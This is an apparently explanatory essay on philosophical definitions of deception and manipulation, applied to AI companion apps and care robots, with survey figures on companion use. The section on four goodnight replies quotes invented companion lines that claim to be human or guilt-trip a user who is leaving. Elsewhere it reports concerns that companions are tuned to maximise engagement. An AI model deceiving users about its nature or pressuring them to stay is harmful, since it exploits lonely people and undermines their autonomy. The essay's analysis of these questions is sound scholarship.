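# The difference between deception and manipulation, and its bearing on AI companions

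## Companion machines and two complaints about them

Deception and manipulation are two ways of getting other people to think, feel or do things. On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share. To manipulate someone is to steer their beliefs, feelings or choices by artful or unfair means that are neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Philosophers dispute the exact definition of manipulation, and "artful or unfair" is a placeholder for the part they dispute most. The two often occur together, as when a swindler invents a sick child to make a stranger feel sorry for him. Manipulation also seems possible without deception, since someone can work on another person's guilt using only true statements. How the two are related and which is worse are general questions in ethics, but they have become practical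 ones for computer makers because millions of people now keep company with machines.

### The machines and the people who use them

A companion system is a chatbot or robot that people use for friendship, romance or company, whether or not its maker designed it for that. Replika is a phone app in which the user creates a single character and has a relationship with it, sometimes for years. Character.AI offers thousands of characters to talk to. Its maker went into bankruptcy in October 2026, citing legal and regulatory trouble among other causes in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). On December 2 the company named a buyer that had bid more than $32 million and said the platform would keep running, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). State attorneys general who opposed the sale of its data said the platform had more than 21 million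 American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, according to Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

An assistive system is a machine that helps someone with care, health or daily tasks, and often keeps them company. The best-known example is Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal. Care homes give it to residents with dementia, who hold and stroke it, and it responds with movements and cries. Paro doesn't speak, so anything residents believe about it comes from its fur, its eyes and the way it moves.

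General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are harder to classify. Their makers sell them mainly for information and work, but some people also talk to them when lonely. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines AI companions by design, as conversational systems built for sustained social and emotional interaction. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines them by use, so any AI system that provides companionship counts, whatever its designer intended. Companionship between people normally supports both of them. With a machine, Knox and colleagues require only that the user has the impression that the machine also receives support and care from the bond, and they take no position on whether it does. The definition by use is better here because much of the companionship people get from machines comes from products not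 usually classed as companions.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that among US adults who used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI. The comparison is somewhat unfair to specialist apps because the pollsters began by recruiting users of assistants like ChatGPT, which may have excluded people who used only Replika.

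Estimates of how many people use machines this way vary widely, mostly because pollsters count different things. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February. About half used chatbots; 4% of all adults used them for companionship, and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, the figure for emotional support was one in five, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). The Elon pollsters, in May, found a figure of 27% of adult internet users, but they counted anyone who had used an assistant for any of seven purposes, including to amuse or entertain themselves. Only a fifth of that group, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to AI when feeling lonely, which is close to Pew's number for companionship.

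Younger people report more use of AI companions. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third of whom had used AI as a companion. Those who had were lonelier than those who had not, though Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness led to the use or resulted from it. Estimates for American teenagers vary widely. Knox and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that 52% interact with AI companions at least a few times a month, while Nguyen and colleagues cite survey figures of 16% for casual conversation with chatbots and 12% for emotional support. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have tried one, but that figure covers free-time use in general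 and is little evidence of friendship.

Averages also obscure how uneven the use is. Nguyen and colleagues studied chat histories donated by 130 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. The median user contributed 47 conversational turns and the mean was 439, so a few people talked to their companions far more than the rest did. If these machines do harm, much of it would likely fall on those heavy users, and a national percentage is little help in judging how they are doing.

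### What people complain of

Critics make two complaints about such machines. The first, roughly a charge of deception, is that they make people believe false things: that a human is typing, that the chatbot has missed them, or that the seal is pleased to be picked up. The second, roughly a charge of manipulation, is that they influence people's feelings so that users stay longer, pay more or confide more than they would have chosen to on reflection.

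Knox and colleagues separate deception from manipulation in their list of possible harms. They describe deception as being led into a falsehood by someone's willful misrepresentation, and they list separately a loss of autonomy, the capacity to set and pursue one's own ends. The causes they suggest divide similarly. Some designers aim at believability, which means getting users to suspend their disbelief that the machine has emotions and desires. Some train or tune their systems to keep people engaged, as the makers of the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce did explicitly. The first practice could plausibly lead to false beliefs and the second to emotional pressure, but the links Knox and colleagues draw between causes, traits and harms are hypotheses for others to test.

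There is some evidence that users notice both things. In the Elon survey, 36% of companion users agreed that AI cares about their well-being, and 27% reported that their bot at times wants to keep them talking. Neither number is strong evidence. Someone who agrees that AI "cares" may mean only what a customer means by saying that a good bank cares about its customers, and a bot that ends every message with a question could seem to want to keep talking even if nobody planned it. One respondent's comment is perhaps more telling. They wrote that AI did not care about them, "though it is good at making me feel like it does". This person feels cared for but does not seem to have a false belief about the machine.

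Strong attachment does not prove that anyone has done anything wrong. Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs of emotional overreliance, which they define as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. They found at least one such sign in 63.2% of the 114 conversations they analysed, but in only 9.8% of the users' individual messages, and they could see actual harm in 10.5% of the conversations. These findings describe how people rely on a companion. A person can rely heavily on a friend who has never manipulated them, so the complaint about feelings holds only if the machine's side of the conversation caused the reliance, and did so unfairly.

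### Persuasion, coercion and wrongs that can be outweighed

The definition of manipulation mentions two other kinds of influence, rational persuasion and coercion. If Ana wants her brother to drive her to the airport at five in the morning, she might point out that the first train gets in too late and that a taxi would cost more than the flight. This is rational persuasion, which is influencing someone by offering reasons for them to weigh. Her brother can check the timetable, decide that he values his sleep more, and refuse. But suppose he rents a room from her and has nowhere else to go, and she tells him that he will be out on the street by evening if he does not drive. This is coercion, which is influence by force or by a threat that the person cannot reasonably be expected to resist. Her brother understands his situation but has no acceptable way to refuse.

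Many cases fall between these. Ana could tell her brother that the trains are on strike when she knows that they are running. Or she could sigh and remark, truthfully, that she sat beside his hospital bed for a week last spring. Most people would feel that something is off in both cases, but would find it harder to name in the second. He does owe her something, and gratitude can be a good reason for getting up early. Whether she is reminding him of a reason or exploiting a vulnerability may depend on how she makes the remark and what she is counting on to persuade him.

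In moral philosophy, an act is pro tanto wrong if it has a feature that always counts against it, though other considerations may outweigh that feature. Suppose a man has promised to meet a friend for lunch and finds an injured cyclist on the way. He should take the cyclist to hospital and miss the lunch, but the broken promise still counts for something, so he owes his friend an explanation. Even if deception is pro tanto wrong, then, a particular deception may be the right thing to do. For machines, this matters most in care homes. A nurse who tells a frightened woman with dementia that Paro has been waiting for her may be doing something pro tanto wrong and still be doing what she ought to do. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation, too, is always pro tanto wrong.

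### Four replies to a goodnight

An invented example makes it easier to compare the two complaints. Late in the evening, a user of a companion app types "Goodnight, I'm off to bed". The companion might answer in any of these ways:

1. "I'm a real person, you know."
2. "I'll miss you."
3. "After all the time I give you, you're leaving already?"
4. "Before you go, there's something I want to tell you."

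The exchange is meant to be an ordinary one, not part of a story that the user and the companion are making up together. This matters because a lot of companion chat is storytelling. Nguyen and colleagues set aside 41 of their 155 transcripts because these consisted solely of role-play, where a line need not express what the user really thinks or feels. In a vampire romance, "I'm a real person, you know" could be a line of dialogue that fools nobody. Other details are left open, including what the user already believes about the companion, what the company intended when it built the app, and whether the companion in fact has anything to tell. People who agree on exactly what was said may still disagree about which replies deceive, which manipulate, and whether any do both or neither.

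The two complaints are worth separating, even though all four could be called "creepy", because they need different remedies. A false belief can be corrected with the truth, which is easy to supply. A line at the top of the screen can tell users that they are talking to a machine, and anyone who thought a human was typing will no longer think so if they read the line and believe it. But the line doesn't change the wording of the messages below it. If those messages made leaving feel like a betrayal, they may still do so.

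Knox and colleagues reproduce a post from about 2022 by a Replika user who begins, "I know this is an AI, a program, a machine". The user then describes a growing sense of having been negligent, of having created something whose existence depended on the user's attention, and worries about what would become of the companion if the conversations stopped. A notice that the companion was a machine would have told this person nothing new. But the user may still have held a false belief about the machine's feelings, since the user also writes that the companion "tells me she will be alone" and seems undecided about whether she is sentient. The usual notice does not address that belief either. A single post cannot show how common the experience is, though Knox and colleagues also cite earlier research in which Replika users frequently reported feeling compelled to attend to their companions' needs.

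Relieving the emotional pressure would take other measures, such as changing what the companion writes when a user tries to leave, or no longer tuning it to prolong conversations. Some of these could make the first complaint worse. Knox and colleagues recall the Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized digital pet of the 1990s that died if its owner neglected it, which distressed many children. Some well-cared-for Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and moved away, and Knox and colleagues suggest that a similar happy ending might spare users of AI companions some pain at parting. It might well do so, but it would also relieve the user's guilt with a false story about the companion's future.

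## What it is to deceive someone

A companion's happy ending gives a user a false belief only if the user takes it as fact rather than as a story. To decide whether the company has deceived a user, we need a more exact definition of deception than "making people believe false things", which would also cover honest mistakes. On the philosopher Thomas Carson's definition, which Cohen (2017) quotes in full in *Manipulation and Deception*, A deceives B when A intentionally causes B to believe, or go on believing, something that is false and that A does not believe. The philosopher James Mahon's definition, which appears alongside Carson's in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is stricter. It requires A to know or correctly believe that the thing is false, and to bring about B's belief by producing evidence for B to base it on.

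### Testing the conditions

Both definitions require that the belief be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, set in the Spanish Civil War, fascist guards ask a prisoner where his comrade Gris is hiding. The prisoner thinks Gris is with his cousins but tells the guards he is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and the guards find him. The prisoner tried to deceive them about where Gris was and failed, because the belief he gave them was true. He may still have deceived them about his own beliefs, since they presumably thought he was saying what he believed. One remark can produce several beliefs, so a claim that someone was deceived should specify which belief was false.

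Carson and Mahon disagree about what a deceiver has to believe. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but persuades Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is in fact dangerous. On Carson's definition Michael deceives her, because he did not believe what he got her to believe. Mahon's definition requires him to believe that the bridge is dangerous, so on that definition he does not deceive her, at least about the bridge. Carson's verdict seems better. A salesman who says whatever will close the sale, without checking whether it is true, is not much more honest than one who has checked and knows it is false. Mahon could reply that the salesman is a deceiver on his definition too, because he lets the buyer think he knows what he is talking about and is well aware that he doesn't.

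The deceiver also has to cause the belief, or cause it to continue. Suppose a man believes his wife has given up smoking, and she hides the ashtray when she hears him on the stairs. She gives him no new belief, but he would have lost the old one if she had left the ashtray where it was, and Carson and Mahon both count this as deceiving. It is less clear whether someone can deceive by doing nothing, as when an adult hears a child talking about Santa Claus and doesn't correct her.

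Most philosophers also require that the deceiver intend to cause the false belief. Suppose Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on Friday about Lewis and the Christians. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Her words have given Paul a false belief about the talk, but it would be odd to accuse her of deceiving him. Carson would say that she misled him, because he uses "mislead" for causing false beliefs, whether intentionally or not. Requiring intention excludes such accidents from the definition of deception. However, Krstić (2023) argues in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* that behaviour can deceive without any such intention if its function is to mislead.

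Finally, the attempt has to work. "Deceive" is what philosophers call a success verb, like "cure" or "persuade". A girl who tells her mother that she has no homework has lied even if her mother doesn't believe her, but she has deceived her mother only if her mother does. This makes deception harder to establish than lying, because it requires evidence of what the listener believed as well as what the speaker said and meant.

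### Lies, true words and a packed suitcase

Neither definition requires the deceiver to use words. On the most widely accepted definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person so that they will believe it. Lying is therefore one of several ways of trying to deceive.

One way to deceive someone without lying is to say something true that misleads them. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows from two linguists, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him last night. John will naturally take her to mean that she has not seen Valentino. Her answer carries a false implicature, which is something false that a competent listener takes a speaker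 to mean even though the words are literally true. If John believes it, Mary has deceived him without lying. People often feel that misleading him this way is less bad than lying to him. Lycan, in *The morality of deception*, maintains that no good argument supports that feeling.

People can also deceive without speaking. In Immanuel Kant's example, a man packs a suitcase in plain view, as though he were going on holiday, to catch a thief. If the thief sees this and concludes that the man is leaving and the house will be empty, the man has deceived him, though he has not lied, because he has made no statement.

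Cohen and the encyclopedia disagree about how the suitcase does this. Cohen thinks that packing in plain view resembles language, because people commonly understand it to mean "I am about to go on a journey". The encyclopedia treats the packed bag as a natural sign, which indicates a journey as smoke indicates fire. The natural-sign reading fits Kant's case better, since the trap works best if the thief doesn't realize that he is meant to see the packing. Mahon's talk of evidence covers the suitcase on either reading, as well as wearing a wedding ring when single or faking a limp. Any deception caused by Paro's movements and cries would have to be of this wordless kind.

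### When silence deceives

Mahon distinguishes deceiving people, which involves a false belief, from keeping them ignorant. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia is ignorant, while someone who thinks it is Riga is mistaken. If a man hides part of the newspaper so that his mother won't read about an earthquake abroad, he keeps her ignorant of it but, on Mahon's view, doesn't deceive her. Some philosophers call this "negative" deception because he has prevented her from gaining a true belief. That stretches the word a long way, since people who merely keep secrets would also count as deceivers.

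Carson holds that withholding information can amount to deception if there is a clear expectation that the speaker will provide it, or if the speaker has promised to or has a professional duty to. His example is a tax adviser who knows of an exemption that would save her client a lot of money but does not mention it. Carson says that she has deceived the client, who goes home believing there is nothing more to save.

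Mahon, reviewing Carson's *Lying and Deception* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, was not sure that the adviser had deceived her client by keeping silent about an exemption. She had a duty to speak, but that does not show that she intended him to believe anything false. She might have been lazy, or disliked the paperwork, and not thought about what he would conclude. Mahon seems right. Carson's conditions explain how silence can create a false belief. The client expects to hear about every exemption, so he treats hearing nothing as evidence that there are none. Whether the adviser deceived him depends on whether she was relying on him to make that inference.

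In a few settings, silence is practically a statement. *Lying and omissions* (2018) allows that not speaking can count as lying if listeners could construe it as communication. The encyclopedia mentions a 1987 Californian case in which a prospective juror, Eric Meza, did not speak or raise his hand in response to questions. The court treated this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury.

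### The warrant of truth

Novelists write many sentences they believe to be false, but the definitions don't count this as deception, because novelists don't intend readers to believe the sentences. Many philosophers also explain this in terms of trust. To warrant the truth of a statement, as Carson uses the phrase, is to promise or guarantee, explicitly or implicitly, that it is true. Someone who gives directions in the street implicitly gives this guarantee. Novelists and actors performing a play don't, so their audiences have no complaint when a line is false.

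The exemption depends on what the audience can reasonably take the speaker to be doing, so being on stage does not guarantee it. If an actor delivers a line about his life being too short to make the audience believe, falsely, that he himself is dying, and they do, he has deceived them. Outside art, too, a speaker may not be vouching for the truth of what he says. Carson imagines two cynical negotiators who routinely misstate their positions, each knowing that the other does the same. When one of them says "That is the highest I can go", he isn't vouching for it.

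Carson introduced the warrant to define lying, and it lets him say that some liars are not trying to deceive. Suppose a frightened witness saw the defendant commit a murder but testifies that he did not. He only wants the defendant to leave him alone, and would be happy for the jury to disbelieve him. Carson calls this a lie because the witness guarantees the truth of something he knows to be false. Mahon finds this puzzling because Carson also holds that guaranteeing a statement normally invites others to believe it, and Mahon does not see what it means for the witness to invite the jury to believe him without intending them to.

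The view that deception, too, requires a warrant of truth is very common, according to Cohen (2023) in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* Carson's definition of deception has no such requirement, and Kant's suitcase example suggests that deception doesn't need one, since it's hard to see what the man with the suitcase had guaranteed to the thief. Philosophers who want to keep the requirement can extend the warrant. Cohen reports that some restrict it to assertions, some include implicatures, and some include gestures.

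Whether concealing one's intentions counts as deception is harder to settle. The philosopher Radim Bělohrad holds that it does, because it gives others false beliefs about one's state of mind. Cohen replies that conversation carries no general guarantee about motives. If it did, people would have to reveal their inner lives to everyone they dealt with, which would violate their privacy and harm their dignity. A customer who asks an antique dealer the price of a vase need not add that he plans to resell it for ten times as much. Cohen allows exceptions where Carson's conditions hold. For example, a doctor who recommends a drug because its maker pays her is hiding something her patients are entitled to expect her to disclose.

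Cohen's argument is convincing about silence but less so about pretence. If the customer brings an old woman to the shop and calls her "Mum" so that the dealer will think the vase is a birthday present, he has done more than keep his motives private. The case is harder if the customer says nothing but knows the dealer will assume he wants the vase for his own home, and relies on this. For Cohen this is not deception, because buying a vase does not involve promising to explain oneself. On Carson's definition, it seems to depend on whether the customer causes the dealer's belief or only leaves it uncorrected, and people could reasonably disagree about that.

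### A false belief that nobody argued for

Some cases appear to meet all of Carson's conditions without being deception. Pruss (2023), in *Defining deceit*, imagines a teacher who asks questions that lead a student to draw the natural conclusion from a false belief the student already holds. The teacher thinks this conclusion is false too. The teacher has intentionally brought the student to a false belief that the teacher does not share, yet this looks like ordinary teaching. Mahon's definition may give the better answer, because the teacher supplied no misleading evidence.

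In a more extreme case, Andrew operates on Ben while Ben is asleep and stimulates his brain so that he wakes up believing that there are vampires in England. The belief is false, Andrew does not share it, and he caused it on purpose, so on Carson's definition he has deceived Ben. Most people would probably hesitate to call this deception. Andrew has done something terrible to Ben, but he has not told him anything, shown him anything or staged anything for him to see.

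Mahon's requirement of evidence excludes the operation. If Andrew instead writes a book that purports to prove that there are vampires in England, and the book convinces Ben, then Andrew has deceived him, because he produced the evidence on which Ben relied. According to the encyclopedia, the requirement also means that Andrew does not deceive Ben if he merely gets him to read such a book by someone else. But if Andrew knows that the book is rubbish and recommends it so that Ben will believe it, it seems natural to say that he has deceived Ben. It might be enough for a deceiver to offer evidence that he knows is bad, whoever produced it. Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self‐deception and other‐deception*, gives roughly this condition, that deceivers provide what they believe to be fake or insufficient evidence.

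Carson accepts that no definition will match everyone's intuitions, and he offers his own definitions both with and without the requirement of evidence. He thinks what matters morally is that one person has intentionally caused another to have a false belief. His discussion partly persuaded Mahon, who granted in his review that operating on a sleeping person's brain should at least be "up for consideration" as deception.

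Others defend narrower definitions. *Deceiving versus manipulating* defends one based on evidence, and Cohen argues for a still narrower one, on which a deceiver must communicate a falsehood and convince the victim of it. Cohen excludes the operation because, in his view, deceiving someone involves engaging their judgment, and Ben never had anything to judge. He classes such mechanical handling of the brain as manipulation.

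## What it is to manipulate someone

When people complain of manipulation, they usually mean something ordinary, such as a mother sulking until she got her way or a salesman flattering them into buying a bigger car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics of this kind, including charm, nagging, exaggeration, peer pressure and making people doubt their own judgment. It is hard to see what these tactics have in common. Robert Noggle, who wrote the entry, defends one of the main competing accounts of manipulation.

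Defining manipulation as influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion is too broad, because the definition includes plenty of harmless influence. A woman who smiles at a clerk or wears a suit to a job interview wants to make a good impression, but she isn't offering reasons or threatening anyone. Cohen uses both examples in *An Elusive Concept* (2025) and adds that wearing just anything to the interview could even be disrespectful.

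A guilt trip is a good test for the rival accounts. Suppose Ana's brother has refused to drive her to the airport, so she sighs and reminds him, truthfully, of the week she spent at his hospital bed. He feels guilty and agrees to drive her, though he knows exactly what she is doing. A companion app that reproaches its user for saying goodnight does something that looks similar, but philosophers developed most of these accounts with people in mind, so it is fairer to test them on a person first.

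### Influence that nobody notices

One old idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason, but this doesn't describe anything on the encyclopedia's list. Ana's brother, for example, has to think about her remark for it to have any effect. Subliminal advertising would clearly be manipulation of this kind if a message flashed too fast to read could send cinema audiences out to buy Coke, but it almost certainly can't. Philosophers can loosen the idea so that any non-rational influence counts as bypassing reason, but then the smile and the suit become manipulative too.

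Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a more promising version in 2019. They define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits some cases very well. There is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die. A surgeon who picks the first phrasing to get a patient's consent says nothing false. The patient understands every word but doesn't notice how the phrasing influences them, so they have no chance to resist it.

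But a lot of manipulation is done openly. A teenager who asks for a new phone eight times a day isn't hiding anything, and Ana's brother could describe her method to a friend. Some philosophers reply that manipulators have to hide their intentions, even if their methods are visible. Radim Bělohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield requires only that they be able to deny the real ones plausibly. Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while ruining him, fits both accounts. Ana could also say that she was only mentioning the hospital. But if she added "and yes, I am trying to make you feel bad", her remark would be less subtle but probably almost as effective.

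Susser and his colleagues could answer that the brother notices the remark but not how strongly it affects him. By that standard, even giving someone a good reason would seem to count as manipulation, since hardly anyone knows exactly how strongly any consideration moves them. Hiding an influence often helps it work, and this may matter a great deal when the influence is a screen layout or a choice of wording. But a definition that requires the influence to be hidden leaves out the tactics that people complain about most at home.

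### Leading someone astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from the image of a manipulator adjusting a person's psychological levers. He thinks there are three main levers, and that each has settings people aim at:

- Beliefs should be true, and the ones people attend to should be relevant to the matter at hand.
- Desires should match what the person believes there is most reason to do.
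- Emotions should rest on true beliefs, suit the situation, and draw attention to what is important in it.

In Noggle's view, a person acts manipulatively when they try to make someone fall short of these ideals. Philosophers call this a trickery account, where trickery means inducing a faulty belief, feeling or reason. Deception is the special case of inducing a false belief. Iago is the model manipulator because he influences Othello in all these ways: he draws Othello's attention to a misplaced handkerchief, gets him to misread it, and then feeds the jealousy that follows.

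The account also covers subtler cases. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. She wants Lebanese food and he wants Chinese, so he sulks. Gretel already knows what he prefers, and he tells her nothing false. He wants her sympathy to make his preference count for more than it should when it is her turn to choose.

Noggle judges the fault by the influencer's own standards, just as whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. So a campaigner who describes starving children vividly, to get a listener to care as much as she thinks he should, isn't manipulating him, even though she is trying to change his feelings. The same speech would be manipulation if she thought the suffering was irrelevant to his decision. Noggle's account has an advantage over lists of forbidden methods, since almost any method of influence can be used well or badly.

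Whether Ana manipulates her brother then depends on what she thinks he owes her. If she believes that a week at his bedside easily earns her a lift, she is reminding him of a reason to give her one. But if he has since spent three weekends painting her flat, and she privately thinks they are even, she is trying to make him feel guiltier than she thinks he should, and the remark is manipulative. This matches a common way of judging such remarks, but it has the awkward consequence that people who sulk because they sincerely believe their wishes matter more than other people's aren't acting manipulatively. Noggle accepts this and says that their fault is selfishness, though the people who have to live with them may not see much difference. Other trickery theorists, such as Jason Hanna, ask instead whether the belief or feeling really is faulty, so on their view Ana could manipulate her brother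 without realising it.

In 2014, Anne Barnhill defined manipulation as directly influencing people's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the same ideals, in ways that typically go against their self-interest or probably do in the circumstances. Her definition requires that the person actually fall short, while Noggle's requires only an attempt to bring that about. Giving someone an illusion that usually does people good, and is doing so now, would not count. Ana's remark would still count if it made her brother feel too guilty, because excessive guilt is seldom good for the person who feels it.

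Cohen objects that making someone feel guilty can be manipulative even when the guilt is deserved. Societies have norms about who may rebuke whom, when, and how far they may go. Suppose Ana's brother does owe her the lift, and she brings up the hospital at dinner in front of his new girlfriend. She may make him feel exactly as guilty as he should, but the way she does it still looks manipulative.

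Charm and peer pressure are even harder for a trickery account to explain. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines Taylor, who finds a cheap room in an expensive city by joining a fraternity that drinks heavily. Taylor hates drinking but feels he must join in to keep his place. This pressure can work without anyone giving him a false belief or an unsuitable emotion, since a cheap room is a reasonable thing to want. Charm can also work without falsehood. Cohen describes a flatterer who praises a colleague only for things he truly admires, but does it constantly because he knows that she goes out of her way for people who flatter her. Noggle could say that she gives the praise too much weight, which would make this a fault of relevance.

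That reply does not help with another of Cohen's cases. A beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then approaches the father while he has his hand in his pocket and his children are watching. The father gives, acting on values he really holds. Giving in the street would not have been a mistake, and giving in the shop doesn't seem to be one either, yet the beggar has manipulated him.

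### Making it hard to say no

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in their 1986 history of informed consent, describe a doctor who wants a patient to take a drug and makes it clear that refusing will be upsetting. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but he agrees because he feels intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden and her colleagues class such cases as manipulation because they lie between persuasion and force.

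This suggests a scale, with rational persuasion exerting no pressure, coercion exerting the most, and manipulation somewhere in the middle. On this view, manipulation makes refusing worse for the person without coercing them. This easily accounts for nagging, peer pressure and the friend who becomes unpleasant when he doesn't get his way. It also gives a different reading of Ana's remark, in which the guilt matters less than the week of coolness her brother expects if he stays in bed. He may expect that coolness whether or not he owes her anything.

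But much manipulation involves no pressure. Someone who mentions his favourite option first, knowing that the order affects what people choose, hasn't made the other options any worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who write about pressure hold only that it is one form of manipulation, so they can accept such cases.

More seriously, the scale doesn't put cases in the right order. In one of Cohen's examples, a gang member threatens to beat a man up unless he hands over his shoes. In another, a rich man who enjoys toying with people offers a million dollars for them. The offer may well be harder to refuse than the threat, yet the threat is coercive and the offer, in Cohen's view, is manipulative. Some readers will think the offer is merely vulgar, but the comparison still makes it hard to believe that coercion is just manipulation with more force.

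Good reasons can also make refusal uncomfortable. If Ana's brother had promised her the lift and she said "You promised", he would feel bad about refusing, but she would only be pointing to an obligation he already had. A pressure account has to separate the discomfort Ana adds from the discomfort the facts cause, which is hard to do when she sighs and makes a true remark about a hospital.

### One account for both

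Joel Rudinow (1978) tried to cover both kinds of case with an either-or definition. He first suggested that people manipulate when they use deception or pressure, or play on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when it targets a weakness that should leave the other person unable to resist, so he shortened the definition to deception or playing on a supposed weakness. Ana fits this definition if she is counting on her brother being unable to bear seeming ungrateful, but she may not if she would have said the same to anyone who had been in hospital.

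Two-part definitions of this sort cover more examples than either part would alone, but they don't explain why people use one word for two such different things. There may be no explanation. "Jade" refers to two different minerals, and the word is still useful. Most philosophers would still prefer to look for something the two kinds of manipulation have in common before accepting that there is no explanation.

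In a 2025 book, Noggle proposes that manipulators induce mistakes. With trickery, the mistake is a faulty belief, desire or emotion. With pressure, it is akrasia, or weakness of will, which is acting against one's own judgment of what would be best. Suppose Ana's brother thinks that she can afford a taxi, that he has done enough for her, and that he needs the sleep. If he agrees anyway because he can't stand the look on her face, then on Noggle's account she has manipulated him through pressure. If her remark instead convinces him that he owes her more than he does, she has manipulated him through trickery. The same remark could work either way, which may be why philosophers disagree about how to classify guilt trips. The encyclopedia uses them to illustrate trickery, while Klenk lists them among the pressuring tactics that trickery can't explain.

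A third possibility is that the brother might calmly decide that a peaceful week is worth losing an hour's sleep. Then he has made no mistake, and Noggle would have to say that Ana hasn't manipulated him. Cohen raises this problem for an earlier version of the account, using an example of Barnhill's. A couple are arguing about whether to go camping, and the one who is losing calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer. The other parent gives in, correctly judging that it is now better to go than to disappoint them. Nobody has made a mistake, but this looks like a textbook case of manipulation.

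Noggle could reply that the camper only changed someone's circumstances and left the person's mind alone. In 1996 he set aside such cases, comparing them to herding cattle and influence on the mind to riding a horse. Cohen answers that ordinary usage doesn't respect this boundary and that the two kinds of influence blend into each other. The example supports Cohen, since the camper called the children because of how it would feel to let them down, which is a good deal closer to influencing the mind.

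Massimo Renzo, also writing in 2025, defines manipulating people as intentionally interfering with their efforts to respond adequately to their reasons, so that they fall short. They may fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. He denies that manipulation bypasses people's reason, because the manipulator needs it and turns it against itself. This describes a guilt trip well. Ana's remark, which would be useless on a callous brother, works because hers takes his obligations seriously. She uses that seriousness to make him misjudge what they require.

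Renzo can also partly account for the beggar case. If the father gave mostly to avoid embarrassment, he did a good thing for the wrong reason. But it is unclear which reasons count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they might be moral or prudential, and might depend on the facts or on what the person believes. Ana's brother may have a moral reason to drive her and a prudential reason to sleep, and Renzo's definition gives different results depending on which one she has interfered with.

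Klenk focuses instead on the influencer's attitude, arguing that manipulators are careless about whether their influence shows people any reasons.

### Doing without a definition

Cohen thinks that the search for a definition was a mistake. Part of his argument concerns Moti Gorin's theory that giving people good reasons can be manipulative if the giver has other motives. Suppose Dina asks David whether she should go to a party, and he truthfully tells her that she would meet useful people there. He also hopes she will bring a friend he likes, but this doesn't seem to make his answer manipulative. If instead Dina is attracted to David, he knows it, and he seeks her out to give her the same advice for the same motive, this does seem manipulative. Gorin's definition gives no reason to think it matters who started the conversation. A better definition could mention it, but Cohen thinks that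 there is no end to such details, and that people need a feel for manipulation before they can apply any definition of it.

He proposes that manipulation is a cluster concept. Such a concept has a set of typical features, none of which every case must have, and a case is clearer the more of them it has. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, names ten:

- the kind of intention behind the influence
- how intense that intention is
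- getting into the other person's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting rational control
- a lack of transparency
- the effect on the person
- whether the influencer acts for his own sake
- making the person a pawn in a larger plan
- how little anyone would expect such influence in the situation

A metaphor unifies the cluster. Cohen argues that to see an influence as manipulation is to see it as operating a person the way one operates a mechanism.

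On this account, Ana's remark is a middling case of manipulation, which seems more believable than a flat yes or no. She influences her brother psychologically, exploits a weak spot, and does it for her own benefit. But she does it openly, she has no larger plan, and siblings tend to expect this from each other. If she had sat by his hospital bed to get lifts from him later, the case would be much nearer the centre of the cluster.

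The drawback of the list is that it has no weights, so two people can agree about every feature of a case and still disagree about whether it is manipulation. The concept is also very broad. Cohen counts it as manipulation to soothe a shy guest's insecurities by non-rational means so that the evening goes better, though many people would call that good manners. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, are less worried about unclear boundaries. They adapt a comparison with mountains, which geologists study even though no exact conditions separate a mountain from a hill. They also warn that testing definitions against cases relies on intuitions, which may be those of educated Westerners and not of people in general. That is a reason to trust judgments about the beggar and the party less than the judgment that Iago is manipulative, which hardly anyone would dispute.

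The disagreement continues. De Marco and Davies explain in *Manipulation* that the *Journal of Practical Ethics* planned a September 2026 issue in which Noggle and Cohen would each set out a view and reply to the other. Four more philosophers were to comment in March 2027.

### Whether manipulation is wrong by definition

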